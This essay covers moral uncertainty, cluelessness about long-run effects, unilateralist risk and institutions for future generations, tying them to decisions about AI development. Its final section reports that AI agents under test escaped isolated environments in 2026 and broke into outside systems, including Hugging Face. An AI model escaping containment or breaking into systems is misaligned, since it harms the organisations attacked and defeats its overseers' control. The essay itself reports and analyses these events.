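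Forecasts about AI cover much shorter periods but also seem to be going wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, surveys experts on AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent results on AI benchmarks suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The error covers only a few years and concerns a subject the forecasters study. To foresee the effects of a decision about AI, they would also have to predict how governments, companies and the AI systems themselves would respond to it.

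### Small causes and unknown descendants

A forecaster can do well without knowing what difference any particular decision will make, but a person choosing between options needs to know this. Some philosophers think people have almost no idea. They call this *cluelessness*, which means having no justified view on whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize the general argument. Actions that affect who is born plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects. Many of the most important actions affect who is born, and a very large number of trivial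 ones help to cause actions that do. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean" of an action's total consequences.

Lenman used this against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, because he thought an ethical theory must be able to guide people. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows his title, objects that what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can track it. That may defend consequentialism as a theory, but it would not by itself help somebody who has to decide. The problem also affects other ethical theories, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

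In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts that even trivial actions have enormous effects. If she helps an old lady across the road, she delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and does different things for a lifetime. The number of people affected in this way grows with each generation, whereas earlier philosophers had hoped that effects fade like ripples on a pond.

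The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero, far more than the value of helping an old lady across a road. But the person deciding whether to help doesn't know if the total will be good or bad. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the person assigns both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the *expected* difference between the options, and the person can decide based on the effects they can foresee.

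This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself when applied carelessly. For a book of unknown colour, it gives a chance of one half that the book is red if the options are "red" and "not red", but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow. Lenman rejected the principle for this reason. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. Her reply is convincing when the two stories are exact mirror images, as they are for the old lady. She calls such cases *simple* cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

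### When the long-run effects point both ways

In Greaves's *complex* cases, people have some reason to think the unforeseeable effects of one option would be systematically better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her main example is handing out insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria.

Suppose a bednet policy saves 1,000 children who each live another sixty years, a direct benefit of 60,000 years of life. The policy may also increase the population as those children have children, although parents may have fewer children if they expect them to survive. A larger population might include more scientists and be better at dealing with global dangers, but it might also use more land and energy and make those dangers worse. If foreigners pay for the nets, citizens may put less pressure on their own government to provide decent health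 care, which could weaken the country's politics for decades.

Suppose that civilisation could otherwise support eight billion people for a million years, for a total of eight quadrillion years of life. If the policy raised the chance of losing all of this by 1 in 133 billion, a change too small for any study to detect, the expected loss would equal the whole direct benefit.

Suppose somebody thinks the policy will change the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion but isn't sure in which direction. This change is worth 800,000 years of life, gained or lost. If *p* is the probability that the change is for the better, the policy's expected value is 60,000 + 800,000 × (2*p* − 1) years of life.

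| Probability that the long-run effect is good | Expected value of the policy |
|---|---|
| 45% | −20,000 years of life |
| 50% | +60,000 years of life |
| 55% | +140,000 years of life |

The policy looks bad if *p* is below 46.25% and good if it is above. Demographers and political scientists can argue about which way the effect goes, but they have no evidence that could distinguish 45% from 55%. The principle of indifference doesn't justify choosing exactly 50% either, because the arguments about scientists and land are not symmetrical. The long-run effect would matter less if civilisation were likely to end soon for some other reason, as in Tarsney's model. But if the future in this example were a hundred times shorter, a change in risk a hundred times larger would give the same result.

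A person who can't settle on one value of *p* might keep the whole range from 45% to 55%. Greaves considers three views of what they may then do. A permissive rule allows an option unless some alternative does better at every probability in the range, so they may either fund the nets or not. A strict rule forbids an option if some alternative does better at even one probability in the range, so it forbids both choices. On the third view, there is no fact about which options are allowed, and she thinks this view best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

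In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied the permissive rule to charitable giving in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. He concluded that no compelling theory of decision-making supports the movement's usual priorities if its members care about the long term and admit how uncertain they are.

Greaves is less sure that the problem is deep. People choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also face good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most manage without feeling paralysed. But somebody choosing a job mainly cares about the next few decades of their own life and can usually resign. They also know many people who have made similar choices, whereas nobody trying to improve the next million years does.

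### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In the bednet example, the person deciding at least knows what the possible effects are, but people sometimes miss an effect entirely. From about 1930, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because, unlike the older gases, they were not flammable or toxic. Nobody at the time had considered that these gases might damage the ozone layer, let alone estimated how likely it was. Chemists only worked out in 1974 that they could destroy ozone.

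In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues that such unawareness undermines every attempt to choose by total consequences. He holds that a person who prefers one action for impartial reasons needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would also rate it higher. But people haven't conceived of some relevant outcomes, and they picture others so vaguely ("misaligned AI takes over", for instance) that they can't say how good or bad those would be. He concludes that nobody currently has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other.

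If this is right, nobody can say whether waiting until humanity is wiser would have better or worse total consequences than going ahead now. DiGiovanni thinks people would still have some reasons for choosing how to act, such as reasons to be honest and compassionate, because these don't depend on adding up effects across the universe.

His critics often reply that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, as they did for the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from knowing that they balance. A person who discovers one new danger has learned something about the dangers still undiscovered, so the unknown effects no longer cancel in expectation. Robi Rahman, commenting on the post, saw this as good news, since people could use the new information to improve their estimates. DiGiovanni responded that the information points in several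 directions at once. The cancelling argument therefore works for accidents of timing, where nothing favours one direction, but not where some mechanism connects the action to the result, as it does for most large policies.

Another reply is that some kinds of action are robust. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. This is sensible advice for anyone with no particular reason to expect the effects to reverse later. But a good record covers only the effects people have seen so far, under the conditions of the time. Publishing scientific results openly has helped people for centuries, but publishing a paper that explained how to make a pandemic virus would be dangerous. Promoting wisdom and cooperation might be a more robust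 strategy. Another commenter, Elias Schmied, doubts that the dangers people have suggested could outweigh the obvious benefits of promoting them, though he admits he has thought about the dangers only a little.

A third group of critics would go with their best guess. One of them, Lewis, argues that people's guesses about difficult political questions are better than chance, so their guesses about which actions are better deserve some trust too. Tetlock's results support the claim about political questions for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. They give much weaker support to the claim about actions, because nobody has scored a guess about an action's total consequences. The possibilities that occur to people may also be a biased sample, for example because people notice the ones they find interesting.

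*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks DiGiovanni when understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess to be worth anything. He says this happens when the result of a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The bednet calculation has this problem, since moving *p* from 45% to 55% reverses the answer. But this doesn't show that every comparison is equally fragile. Many people will find it easier to doubt one of DiGiovanni's premises than to believe that there is no impartial reason to prevent a nuclear war. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive total consequences directly, so strong intuitions about them prove little. His argument seems stronger against fine-grained comparisons between decent-looking policies than against the claim that it is better to avoid destroying civilisation.

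Another reply in support of that claim is that some outcomes, such as extinction, are stable once the world reaches them. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than survival only needs to know whether an action makes extinction more or less likely in the period they can foresee. Astronomers can predict the paths of large asteroids for about a century, so the decision to deflect one that was certain to hit the Earth would be fairly easy to judge.

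Even here, it can be uncertain whether an action will help or harm. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push harmless ones towards it. Building the system in advance might therefore add to the danger, although using it on an asteroid already heading for the Earth would not. DiGiovanni objects more generally that people can't control their influence on such lasting outcomes precisely enough.

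The reply also faces a problem when an action affects the chances of more than one stable outcome. Suppose a world government would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points and raise the chances of a permanent tyranny and of a good future by one point each. On a scale where extinction counts as 0 and a good future as 100, the world government would be an improvement only if permanent tyranny were better than −100. Even if its supporters knew exactly how it would change every probability, they would still have to judge how bad the tyranny would be before they could know whether to create it.

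## How likely is it that present moral views are seriously wrong?

Even if someone could foresee everything a permanent tyranny would do, they would still have to judge how bad it was. People have often made such moral judgements confidently and got them wrong. The Romans owned slaves and crucified criminals, yet thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice.

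In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) thinks that people in today's liberal Western societies, like the Romans, are probably responsible for a moral catastrophe. He defines this as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. His benchmark is harm to about a million people a year, or something equally bad, and the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult.

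### The argument from past societies

Williams's *inductive* argument is that nearly every other society has committed serious wrongs without realising it. He doubts that anyone could name a society, other than his own, that avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and the routine torture of prisoners. Many of the people responsible seem to have been sincere. Inquisitors tortured in the name of a God they called good, and imperial soldiers were proud to spread civilisation.

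His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that people reached the correct values at exactly that moment. He expects a generation with entirely correct values to have parents who came very close, and his own parents' generation did not.

Williams admits that he is not a historian and is giving his own impression. But suppose historians examined fifty past societies and found a moral catastrophe in every one. Laplace's rule of succession would give a 51 in 52 chance, or 98%, of finding one in the next society. But societies copy one another's religions, laws and prejudices, so the fifty might amount to far fewer independent cases. With only five, the chance would be 6 in 7, or 86%. The rule also treats the present as another random draw, but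 a society that has abolished slavery may have fewer terrible mistakes left to make. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Romans could have said the same after they banned human sacrifice. Nobody knows how many mistakes are left, so we can't get a precise probability from this argument.

Williams uses present values to condemn the past while arguing that those values are unreliable. Objecting to this would do little to defend present values, because if people today are wrong to condemn Roman slavery, their moral views are seriously wrong.

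### The argument from many possible mistakes

Williams's *disjunctive* argument, which doesn't rely on history, is that a society could be morally wrong in many ways. It could be wrong about who matters morally, how to punish criminals, or what it owes the world's poor or future generations, and it could err in either direction on each. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If they don't, a culture that pressures women into raising children they did not plan to have may be needlessly disrupting a huge number of lives. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, this is equivalent to killing a million people a year.

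Suppose somebody is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. The chance that at least one practice is catastrophic is therefore about 54%, even though the person has good reason to feel confident about each.

Williams considers these figures conservative, because a full list would be longer and because opposite mistakes exclude each other. A society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and when two mistakes can't occur together, the chance of making at least one is higher than if the two were independent. But mistakes can also share a cause. A society that wrongly believes animal suffering doesn't matter will be wrong about farming, fishing and animal experiments. Shared causes make it more likely that a society has either many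 mistakes or none.

| Confidence in each of 15 practices | Chance of at least one catastrophe if mistakes always occur together | If they are independent | If they never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 54% | 75% |
| 99% | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The disjunctive argument therefore doesn't support any particular probability either. Williams chose 95% as an illustration, and nobody has a record of scored moral judgements that would give a better figure. The argument is more useful for permanent decisions, where people may be able to tolerate only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake. If someone made all fifteen practices permanent and was 99.9% sure of each, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 1.5%, or roughly fifteen times that limit, if the judgements were independent.

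People can't avoid every catastrophe by being cautious. A country that fights fewer foreign wars sheds less blood but may abandon people to tyrants. Williams therefore recommends preparing for a mistake that nobody has identified yet. A society can do this by making intellectual progress, especially in ethics, an urgent priority, and by keeping its laws, cities and finances flexible enough to change. He criticises the Americans who wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution instead of just giving Congress the power to ban it. Later legislators, who had lived under Prohibition, then needed a supermajority to end it.

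A blogger praises Williams in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that borrows his title, but is convinced mainly by factory farms, which produce nearly all meat and which he thinks are already a moral catastrophe.

### What philosophers disagree about

Professional philosophers are divided about eating meat, and about many questions that will matter more in the long-term future. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey they carried out in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them, or 23%, completed it. These are some of the answers that respondents accepted or leaned towards:

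| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53.2%, satisfied desires 18.6%, pleasant experience 12.7% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48.0%, no 44.9% |
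| Would you survive if a digital copy replaced your brain? | No 54.2%, yes 27.5% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |

Deontology judges actions largely by duties and rights, and virtue ethics starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one theory, but no more than 37% chose any one of them. If exactly one of the theories is right, at least 63% of these philosophers do not accept it.

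The answer to the uploading question could determine whether a civilisation that moved everyone onto computers had saved its members or killed them. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about population ethics, which is about how to compare populations of different sizes and may matter even more.

The respondents agreed much more about some current practices. About 82% considered early abortion permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. This agreement may partly reflect a shared background, since 56% worked in the United States and 80% described themselves as analytic philosophers, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were also more likely to reply. Correcting for gender and specialisation changed few results by more than three percentage points, but the researchers could not correct for differences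 they had no data on.

Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009. Among philosophers who answered both, support for most positions shifted by less than two points. Support for consequentialism fell by 4.0 points and support for virtue ethics rose by 4.4. These are net figures, so some changes of view could have cancelled out, but eleven more years of work did not settle which theory is right. A decade's pause would probably not settle it either, unless people reflected in a very different way.

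### How much one mistake could cost

Even a society that avoided cruelty and poverty might miss most of what it could have achieved. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. They describe mistakes that its citizens might never notice.

Moral views disagree about how to value a population. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everybody's wellbeing, so a civilisation that stayed in one solar system would waste nearly all its opportunities. On a critical-level view, a person's wellbeing adds value only to the extent that it exceeds a threshold, and any shortfall below the threshold is subtracted. A vast population of mildly happy people could then be worse than nobody at all.

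Digital minds raise a similar difficulty. People who own them like software may treat them terribly. But if people give digital minds full voting rights, the minds may multiply until they control society, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. There is often no policy that every reasonable moral view would accept.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 80% of what is possible on each, it gets about 11% of the possible value (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). To get half, it would have to score about 93% on every factor.

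If the ten factors add up with equal weight instead, the same society gets 80%. Complete failure on one factor would then lower the total by at most ten percentage points, whereas it would reduce the total to zero if the factors multiply. Improving the worst factor also matters more if they multiply, because raising it from 10% to 20% doubles the total, compared with a gain of one percentage point if they add. A society that is confident about nine questions and hopeless at the tenth could therefore risk making its values permanent if the factors add, but not if they multiply.

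In their illustration, a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average value is about 3% of the maximum, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 futures reach at least half the maximum. If value were the average of the factors instead, half of futures would reach that level.

Multiplying the factors seems right in some cases. On the total view, a population of beings that feel nothing has no value, however large it is. Multiplication also seems roughly right for people's lives, since chronic pain or severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. But freedom may still be worth something in a society with little diversity, and the number of factors is partly arbitrary. If health is split into physical and mental health and each scores 80%, the combined contribution falls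 from 80% to 64%, even though nobody's health has changed. The factors are probably not independent either, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also do better on population. If ten random factors always had the same score, their average product would be about 9%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also define their percentages in an unusual way, using gambles. A future worth 11% of the best one is as good as an 11% chance of the best one and an 89% chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse to swap a common-sense utopia for that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill find their view unintuitive too, but argue that most plausible moral theories are demanding in this way. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth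 of what is possible, because people could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies.

Alternatively, value might have an upper limit that even a modest civilisation could approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little difference, because humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of it. A limit on the value humanity itself adds could be low enough to reach. But if good and bad things count separately, even a tiny proportion of suffering in a huge civilisation could cancel out its achievements. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would together be worth nothing, and adding one happy solar system could make the whole nearly ideal, which is hard to believe.

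A future can fall far short of the best one and still be wonderful. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren, since even today's world without its suffering might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The case for caution therefore depends on both how likely people are to miss a better future and how much they care about missing it.

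### Does moral progress show that people find the truth?

Williams's inductive argument also gives some reason for hope, because people did eventually recognise the wrongs on his list. Prevailing views about slavery, democracy and the status of women have changed enormously in a few centuries. If these views changed because people grew wiser, people might correct their remaining mistakes given enough time.

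Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several other explanations. Liberal values might have spread by accident, and modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may also do better economically in an industrial age. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Modern people's approval of these changes is also unsurprising, since their own values are the result.

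The history of abolition is evidence for several of these explanations. Self-interest alone doesn't seem to explain it. In 1833 Britain's Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and Williams accepts that slaveholders in the American South were right to expect abolition to damage their economy. Moral argument presumably had some influence on people who were willing to bear such costs.

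Abolition could have gone differently. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have prevented the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865, after a civil war, another amendment abolished slavery. Many other countries gave up slavery partly because Britain pressed them to. If these countries had abolished it after separate debates, their agreement would be good evidence that people who think carefully tend to reach the same conclusion. It is much weaker evidence if most of them were responding to British pressure.

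None of this makes abolition a mistake, because people can come to hold a true belief for reasons that have little to do with its truth. But why moral views changed matters for predicting further progress. If liberal values spread because industrial economies rewarded them, they might fade if AGI did most of the work and human labour lost its economic value.

People also tend to overlook changes that would count as regress by their own standards. Forethought calculates that if American women had kept having four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people. Someone who accepts the total view may consider smaller families an enormous loss. Many others will find the rise of factory farming more convincing. No factory farms existed in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals raised in them.

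Victims have driven much past moral progress by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens cannot do this, companies might design digital minds that never complain, and people who will never exist cannot object to not existing. The process that ended slavery may therefore be unable to correct the mistakes that matter most in the long-term future.

### What if there are no moral facts?

Williams addresses his argument to moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. He acknowledges that anti-realists can avoid his conclusion. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, nobody can be mistaken about them, and a society that approves of its own practices has no moral errors to discover.

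But people can fail by their own standards too. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in tiny cages because he thinks they feel nothing, and would be horrified to learn that they suffer. He is making a serious mistake even if no moral facts exist. Some anti-realists account for such mistakes by saying that the best outcome for a person to pursue is what an idealised version of them would prefer, such as one who knew all the relevant facts and had no contradictory beliefs.

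An anti-realist can therefore adapt the disjunctive argument. She can ask how sure she is that she would still endorse each of fifteen practices after learning everything relevant and thinking it through. If she is 95% sure of each, and the judgements are independent, there is again about a 54% chance that she would reject at least one. Locking in her present values could then lead to a future she would reject on reflection.

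Fewer people count as morally mistaken on the anti-realist's version than on Williams's. Williams thinks a Nazi who believed he was improving the world still lived a morally disastrous life. An anti-realist can call this man mistaken if he believed false stories about a Jewish conspiracy. If he would still have approved of genocide after correcting every factual error and contradiction in his beliefs, she can oppose him, but she can't appeal to any independent moral fact.

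### Would reflection bring people together?

People with very different moral theories agree that health, education and wealth are usually good. Forethought thinks this agreement may not last. People agree on these things because they are useful for almost any purpose, but advanced technology would let them pursue their ultimate aims much more directly. Someone who values only pleasant experience might want to create minds in permanent bliss, while someone who values achievement and friendship might consider those minds almost worthless.

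If moral realism is true, people who reflect well have a reason to reach the same beliefs. But the correct view might seem strange, even alien, and people who accepted it might not want to act on it. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, this person might conclude that their partner's interests deserve no special weight, but few people today would agree to let that conclusion decide how they spend the money.

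If moral realism is false, people will probably care more about the results of their own reflection, but have less reason to agree. Even two people who decided to maximise pleasure would have to settle which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also choose different ways of reflecting. One might trust her initial intuitions, while the other might give them up for a simpler theory.

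These are reasons to doubt complete agreement, which is a very demanding standard. People who reflected carefully might still agree that torture and extinction are bad, and that could be enough for many decisions. Complete agreement would matter more if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that small moral differences can eliminate most of the future's value.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who disagree can sometimes both get most of what they want. Suppose two groups each control half of a thousand galaxies. One wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and cares little about anywhere else, while the other wants as many happy beings as possible. The first group could keep the Milky Way and trade its other galaxies for something it values more, such as help starting its utopia. It would get nearly everything it wanted, and the other group would have the remaining 999 galaxies.

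Trade helps much less if both groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes. Each then gets about half of what it wants, or about a tenth if there are ten equally powerful groups. They could do better by finding something that satisfies several groups at once, such as beings who are both blissful and wise, but Forethought doubts that this would often work for groups with very specific aims.

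Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. On moral views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that arguments about agreement and trade led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that compromise could matter a great deal even if people never agree about ethics.

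Trade can replace agreement only if people with good moral views have something to bargain with. If a small group took control of the world, it might include no one who held those views. In a democracy, a majority could ban whatever a minority valued most, even if allowing it would have done the majority almost no harm.

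## Are today's institutions able to make and correct such decisions?

Wise people can still make foolish decisions together if the rules they work under reward something other than wisdom. Suppose a minister can spend £100 million on a flood barrier that will probably prevent £1.5 billion of damage in twenty years' time. Taxpayers must pay for it now, the next election is three years away, and one of her successors will get the credit. She may want to build the barrier anyway, but a rival who promises to spend the money on hospitals may then take her job.

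In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters in American presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Longer terms of office would not obviously help, because voters also use elections to remove leaders who decide badly.

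Future people can't vote. If the population stayed at eight billion for the next million years and each person lived for eighty years, about 100 trillion people would live during that period. Today's population would be fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. A parliament could reserve seats for future people, but living people would have to fill them, and the people they represented could never tell them they had got it wrong.

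Competition can also push people to act against their own judgement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries would do the same. The British peer Lord Hunt, who reports this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, sees no sign that the companies can or will pause, since each feels compelled to hurry because the others are.

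This can happen even if every company would prefer a general pause. Suppose each company values a pause by everyone at 3, racing alone at 2, racing when at least one other company races at 1, and pausing when at least one other company races at 0. If *q* is the chance that all the others pause, pausing is worth 3*q* on average and racing 1 + *q*, so a company does better by pausing only if *q* is above one half. A company with one rival that is 90% likely to pause will pause. With nine such rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 0.9^9, or about 39%, so the company races, and the others do the same.

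Inspections could solve this problem if they made each company about 93% sure that each of its nine rivals was pausing. But if a company most wanted to race alone, it would want to cheat even if it knew that everybody else was pausing, so somebody would also have to punish cheats.

### How one actor can decide for everyone

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a different problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), one that arises even among people who share the same aims and aren't competing. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and even one publication would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publishing would do more good than harm. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least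 one publishes is about 65%.

| Actors who can act alone | Chance that someone acts, if each has a 10% chance of error | If each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

To keep the overall chance of a mistake below 1 in 1,000, each of the ten laboratories would have to be wrong less than about once in 10,000 times. These figures assume the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty study, the overall chance would stay at 10%, so the true figure is probably between 10% and the figure for independent mistakes.

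One actor's restraint achieves little in this situation. If one of the ten laboratories promised never to publish, the chance of publication would fall only from 65% to 61%. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish evidence that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April, and within days two German chemists wrote to their country's war ministry about a possible new explosive.

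The simplest remedy is for the actors to decide together. If the ten laboratories voted and needed at least six votes to publish, the chance of a harmful publication would fall to about 1 in 6,800. Where actors can't vote, Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that they allow for their own errors, as experienced bidders do at an auction. The company that bids most for an oil field is often the one that has most overestimated how much oil is there. Similarly, a laboratory that alone wants to publish should suspect that it has made a mistake. The drawback is that people who disagree with everybody else are sometimes right. But if a step is reversible, they can usually try it on a small scale first, so the advice matters most for irreversible steps.

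Giving everyone a veto is a stronger protection. In October 1962, while American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine, its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, he needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. When three officers must all agree, a wrong launch can happen only if all three make the wrong decision.

But vetoes also block good decisions. If ten countries can each veto a treaty that would benefit everyone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again about 65%. In eighteenth-century Poland, any member of parliament could end the session and cancel every law it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Vetoes are useful against irreversible steps, but they can also prevent people from correcting a mistake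 they have already made.

### Offices for future people

Several countries have tried to give future people a representative. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from the government and delay a bill by asking for time to comment on it. Politicians complained about the commission's cost and his power to interfere. They did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and parliament later repealed the law that created the commission.

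In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents, call on authorities to stop environmental damage, comment on bills and take part in court cases. For example, he opposed a plan to build a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage site. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. From 2012, a deputy to the general human-rights ombudsman took over Fülöp's work, with fewer independent powers and a much smaller staff.

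Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. A 2015 act requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations, which the bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner cannot overrule or fine them. When campaigners invoked the act to fight the closure of a secondary school, a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed and described the act's duty as deliberately vague, general and aspirational.

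The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a new motorway around Newport. In 2019 Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of the inspector who had run the public inquiry. This is the best-known success that supporters of the office claim. But Drakeford said his reasons were the cost and the damage to wetlands, and he might have reached the same decision without her.

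Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its seventeen members are all members of parliament. The government must submit a report on the country's long-term future once in each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It seldom handles bills and has no veto. The committee gives politicians from rival parties a regular reason to discuss the next few decades, but its recommendations are not binding, so its effects are hard to measure.

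These cases suggest that governments tend to remove offices that have the power to obstruct them. Israel's and Hungary's offices had more of that power than Finland's, and neither survived for long. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and Orbán also weakened many other checks on his power. But a government that wanted to make an irreversible decision would have a particularly strong reason to remove an office that could stop it, so ordinary legislation probably can't protect such an office when it is most needed.

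International efforts have been slower and weaker. Diplomats preparing for the 2012 Rio summit on sustainable development considered creating a UN high commissioner for future generations, but governments dropped the idea. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to take account of future people's interests and noted the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy, but none of this is legally binding. They do not plan to formally review their progress until a meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

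### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies had to make decisions much faster than that. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models with internet access. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a similar accident at Meta.

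In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy makes some sense for a single company. In the example of the ten laboratories, one company that stopped alone would reduce the danger only slightly, and if it were the most careful of the ten, stopping would give the less careful companies more influence over what happened next. But if every company adopted the policy, none would stop when several were close together, which is when competition would be fiercest and a pause would probably be most useful.

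Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety.

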